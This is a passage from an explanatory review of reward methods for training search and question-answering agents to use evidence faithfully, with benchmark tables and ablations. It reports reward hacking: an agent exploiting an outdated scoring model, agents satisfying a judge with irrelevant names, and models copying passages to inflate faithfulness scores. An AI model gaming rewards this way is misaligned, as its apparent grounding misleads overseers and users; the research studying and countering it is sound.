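The agent also learned to exploit an out-of-date scoring model. When the researchers kept the original scoring model for a second round of training, the agent's reward on the generated questions rose, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Replacing the scoring model with the latest version of the agent prevented most of this drop.

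To check the questions themselves, Qian and colleagues had a language model judge whether 100 questions from each method were answerable from partial contexts:

| Enough to answer | Dr. Zero | Chains with difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| Starting passage | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| One search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
| Any single passage | 88% | 51% | 5% |

This is strong evidence that Dr. Free writes questions with fewer of these shortcuts. It doesn't show that the agent learned to use its evidence better, because the only result the paper reports for the agent is accuracy.

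### Rewarding cited facts

Rewards can also assess the agent's own use of evidence. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward an agent for citing support for every fact in the question. Their reward, CaRR (Citation-aware Rubric Rewards), works like this:

1. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. The Cheong question becomes "Sang-Wook Cheong works as a materials scientist at [university]" and "[university] is in [state]".
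2. After each attempt, a judge model looks for these names in the agent's final response. A fact can count only if the response gives all its names.
3. The judge fills in the names and checks whether the pages that the response cites support the completed fact.
4. A program starts from the answer and follows shared names from one supported fact to the next. It discards any fact that it can't reach.
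5. The evidence score E is the number of remaining facts divided by the number in the question.

The total reward for a correct answer is

R = 0.7 + 0.3 E/E_max

where E_max is the highest evidence score among the attempts at that question. A wrong answer earns 0. For five attempts at the Cheong question, the rewards and GRPO advantages would be:

| Final response | Facts that count | Reward | Advantage |
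|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, names Rutgers, cites both pages | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +0.91 |
| New Jersey, names Rutgers, cites only the Rutgers page | 1 of 2 | 0.85 | +0.52 |
| New Jersey, names Rutgers, cites only Cheong's page | 0 of 2 | 0.70 | +0.13 |
| New Jersey, no explanation | 0 of 2 | 0.70 | +0.13 |
| New York | Not used | 0 | −1.69 |

If only the answer were rewarded, the first four attempts would all have an advantage of +0.45. The third attempt cites nothing that connects Rutgers to New Jersey, so step 4 discards the fact about Cheong's job and the attempt gets no evidence credit. The unexplained guess still has a small positive advantage because it did better than the wrong answer. If all the attempts had been right, the guess would have had a negative advantage.

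Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn while training a 4-billion-parameter agent. These are average accuracies on four benchmarks of difficult web searches:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 36.6% |
| Without the check for names (step 2) | 34.3% |
| Without the connection check (step 4) | 31.9% |
| Answer only | 28.7% |
| Evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

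Without the connection check, agents learned to find names that satisfied one fact but had nothing to do with the answer. The researchers didn't test the reward without the citation check, so its contribution is unknown.

The last row appears to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose coverage credit helped even though wrong answers also earned it. They gave the credit to individual searches, whereas CaRR applies its credit to the whole attempt. When few attempts are right, CaRR's version can therefore reinforce everything in a wrong attempt, including its answer.

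Zhang and colleagues also counted the supported facts that a 30-billion-parameter agent connected to its answers on a set of BrowseComp questions with about ten facts each. The agent connected 4.5 facts per question before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on answers alone and 5.2 after training with CaRR. Answer-only training therefore made the evidence less complete, even though it improved accuracy within the text length used in training. It made the agent prone to answering from the last few steps of a question without checking the rest.

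This measure is the training reward applied to new questions, so it can't rule out that the agent merely learned what the judge accepts. People agreed with 95.1% of the judge's decisions about whether cited pages supported a fact, but this check covered only ten attempts.

### Rewarding text that depends on the evidence

A judge sees only what the agent writes, whereas masking tests whether the passages influenced it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, use this idea in a method called CIPO. After each search, the agent writes some reasoning and usually another query. CIPO computes the probability of that text twice, once normally and once with the agent's attention to the latest search results blocked. If the text has m tokens, the reward is

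s = (1/m) [log p(text | results visible) − log p(text | results masked)]

Suppose the agent reads Cheong's page and then searches for the state Rutgers is in. The query's average log-probability per token might be −0.3 with the page visible and −1.5 with it masked, for a reward of 1.2. If the agent had already settled on New Jersey and was only searching to confirm it, the query might be equally likely with or without the page and receive no reward.

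The reward measures whether the results changed the text, regardless of whether they were relevant. An ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model shows the consequence. The middle columns give the share of attempts whose reasoning depended on evidence of each kind, according to an evaluation that used a language model:

| Reward | Supporting evidence | Irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
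| Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Masking only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

On its own, the masking reward made the agent rely more on both useful and irrelevant text. Combining it with the answer reward reduced reliance on irrelevant text to below its original level.

The improvement in F1 is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The answer-only scores are identical to those Guo and colleagues list for Search-R1, but the same model averaged 42.9 when they trained it with standard GRPO. The full method improved on that average by 7.5 points, and the masking reward alone barely improved on it.

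GPT-5.5, which played no part in training, also classified correct answers by whether they came mainly from the evidence or from the model's own knowledge. It attributed 70.2% of CIPO's correct answers mainly to the evidence, compared with 59.4% for an agent whose reward tracked progress toward the correct answer. By this measure, about three in ten of CIPO's correct answers still came mainly from memory.

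### Rewarding search only when it is needed

An agent that already knows an answer shouldn't have to search for it. If a reward favours dependence on evidence in every case, the agent may learn to make unnecessary searches. Cheng and colleagues' method, Search-G1, therefore estimates two probabilities:

- b, the probability that the model can answer the question without searching.
- d, the probability that its answer would change if the retrieved passages were deleted.

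A correct answer without a search earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to b. A correct answer after searching earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to d(1 − b), minus a small penalty for searching more than once. The second bonus is large only when the model needed the evidence (low b) and its answer depended on it (high d). Every correct answer still earns more than any wrong one.

Running both tests on every attempt would be slow, so two small classifiers estimate b and d from the model's internal activations. The researchers train the classifiers on real tests on 300 questions, then repeat the tests and update the classifiers every 25 training steps because the model keeps changing. After 150 steps, the classifier for d in the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.891 with these updates and 0.608 without them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

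The results below are for that model on 2WikiMultihopQA. The evidence score (maximum 1) is based on how editing a fact affects answers reached through search and whether correct direct answers stay the same.

| Reward | Exact match | Evidence score | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.2 | 0.921 | 3.2 |
| Search-G1 | 47.5 | 0.978 | 2.5 |
| Without the bonus for depending on evidence | 46.3 | 0.829 | 1.8 |
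| Without either use of b | 43.6 | 0.881 | 2.9 |
| Without the penalty for repeated searches | 44.9 | 0.934 | 3.1 |

Removing the bonus for depending on evidence lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points but caused the largest drop in the evidence score. Comparing accuracy alone would have made the bonus look almost unnecessary.

The evidence score is more convincing because it is measured by editing facts, while training used deletions, although the researchers also used the score to choose their settings. They also had people check answers to 600 questions from Natural Questions. Search-G1 gave a correct answer with supporting evidence for 36.0% of them, and an agent trained with GPT-5 as a judge did so for 35.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. The classifiers seem to be about as useful as the judge, without the cost of calling one for every attempt.

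### Copying instead of grounding

A common faithfulness reward for longer answers is the share of sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a model can raise this share by copying. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the rates at which the passages support copied sentences and the model's own, the reward is

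R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose the passages support 97% of the sentences the model copies and 89% of those it writes itself. If the model goes from copying half its sentences to copying all of them, the reward rises from 93% to 97%, although the model has become no better at writing supported sentences.

This is what happened when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a dataset of questions that call for long answers. They also tried two standard defences, a penalty for moving away from the original model and a penalty for copying:

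| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With penalty for moving away | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

Each defence reduced copying but made the model refuse more questions. The copying penalty also produced empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

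Pham and colleagues' fix, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives credit to a sentence only if the passages support it, the question alone isn't enough to support it, and less than half of it is copied from the passages in runs of five or more words. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences in the sampled answers, so an unsupported sentence can't benefit from appearing in a good answer.

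Across the 20 combinations of four models and five datasets, the error rate for sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, according to a judge that wasn't used in training. Human annotators found 33.2% of one model's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. However, a close paraphrase still counts as the model's own writing, and after training the models refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer.

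The copying test doesn't suit short answers, since a correct answer such as "New Jersey" should match the text exactly. But other evidence rewards could have a similar weakness. For example, CIPO would reward an agent for repeating a distinctive phrase from the search results, because masking the results makes the phrase much less likely. The answer reward limits this only if repeating the phrase makes the agent less likely to answer correctly.

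### Does faithfulness cost accuracy?

The drop in exact match from 45.5 to 27.6 shows that training for faithfulness can badly damage accuracy. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, conclude that such training doesn't have to reduce accuracy. They trained readers on fixed sets of passages with CRAFT, which combines rewards for the right answer and format with a judge's assessment of the reasoning. The full version also rewards citing the gold passages, so it isn't answer-only supervision, but one simpler version omits the citation reward.

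That version gives the clearest test of what the judge adds. The scores are for a 7-billion-parameter reader, and "faithful" is the share of responses whose reasoning the judge found consistent and supported:

| Reward | MuSiQue exact match | MuSiQue faithful | HotpotQA exact match | HotpotQA faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.4 | 76.5% | 60.1 | 93.7% |
| Answer and format | 46.2 | 81.7% | 60.9 | 93.0% |
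| Answer, format and judge | 48.0 | 83.2% | 62.6 | 95.0% |

The judge's reward improved accuracy by nearly two points on both datasets. On MuSiQue, most of the improvement in faithfulness came from rewarding the answer. On HotpotQA, where shortcuts work better, faithfulness dropped slightly with the answer reward, though this may be chance.

The same judge model gave both the reward and the scores, but people agreed with it on 93.0% of its checks in a sample of 500 responses. Model size also matters, since a reader with 0.5 billion parameters stayed near zero accuracy with the full version.

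CRAFT's result probably differs from Pham and colleagues' first result because CRAFT continued to reward correct answers. Their plain faithfulness reward had no term for correctness, so the model lost no reward by leaving out the answer. Training can also prevent this without an answer reward, since Authored-Sentence Credit has none and kept exact match on ASQA within one point of the original models' scores.

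### Annotation and computing costs

Most of the newer methods replace human labels with more computation:

| Method | Evidence labels from people | Additional work in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | About 100 to 1,200 marked texts | A component that marks evidence |
| Asai and colleagues | Gold passages from Natural Questions | One reader run for each omitted passage, then a model that labels every passage |
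| Dr. Free | None | Six scoring passes for a two-step question |
| CaRR | None | A judge model for each attempt |
| CIPO | None | One more scoring pass for each attempt |
| Search-G1 | None | Repeated tests on 300 questions |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | None | One more check for each sentence the model wrote |
| CRAFT, full version | Gold passages for 20,000 questions | A 30-billion-parameter judge for each attempt |

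A small set of evidence labels can be quick to produce. At Natural Questions' rate of 80 seconds per item, 100 annotations would take a little over two hours, though chains of evidence take longer to mark. However, labels may not improve the training signal. When Guo and colleagues masked only the supporting evidence, which requires labels, a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 44.8 F1, compared with 45.6 when they masked all the search results.

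The methods vary more in how much computation they need. CIPO's second scoring pass added 4.6% to 9.2% to the time per training step. A full round of training took 8.6 hours with Dr. Free, compared with about 22 hours with Dr. Zero, because Dr. Zero had to run its agent repeatedly on every question to measure difficulty. CaRR trains on 2,234 questions, with eight attempts at each and three passes through the data, so about 54,000 attempts have to be judged. It also splits questions into facts, which requires each question to state every step. This works for synthetic multi-hop questions but not for many open-ended ones.
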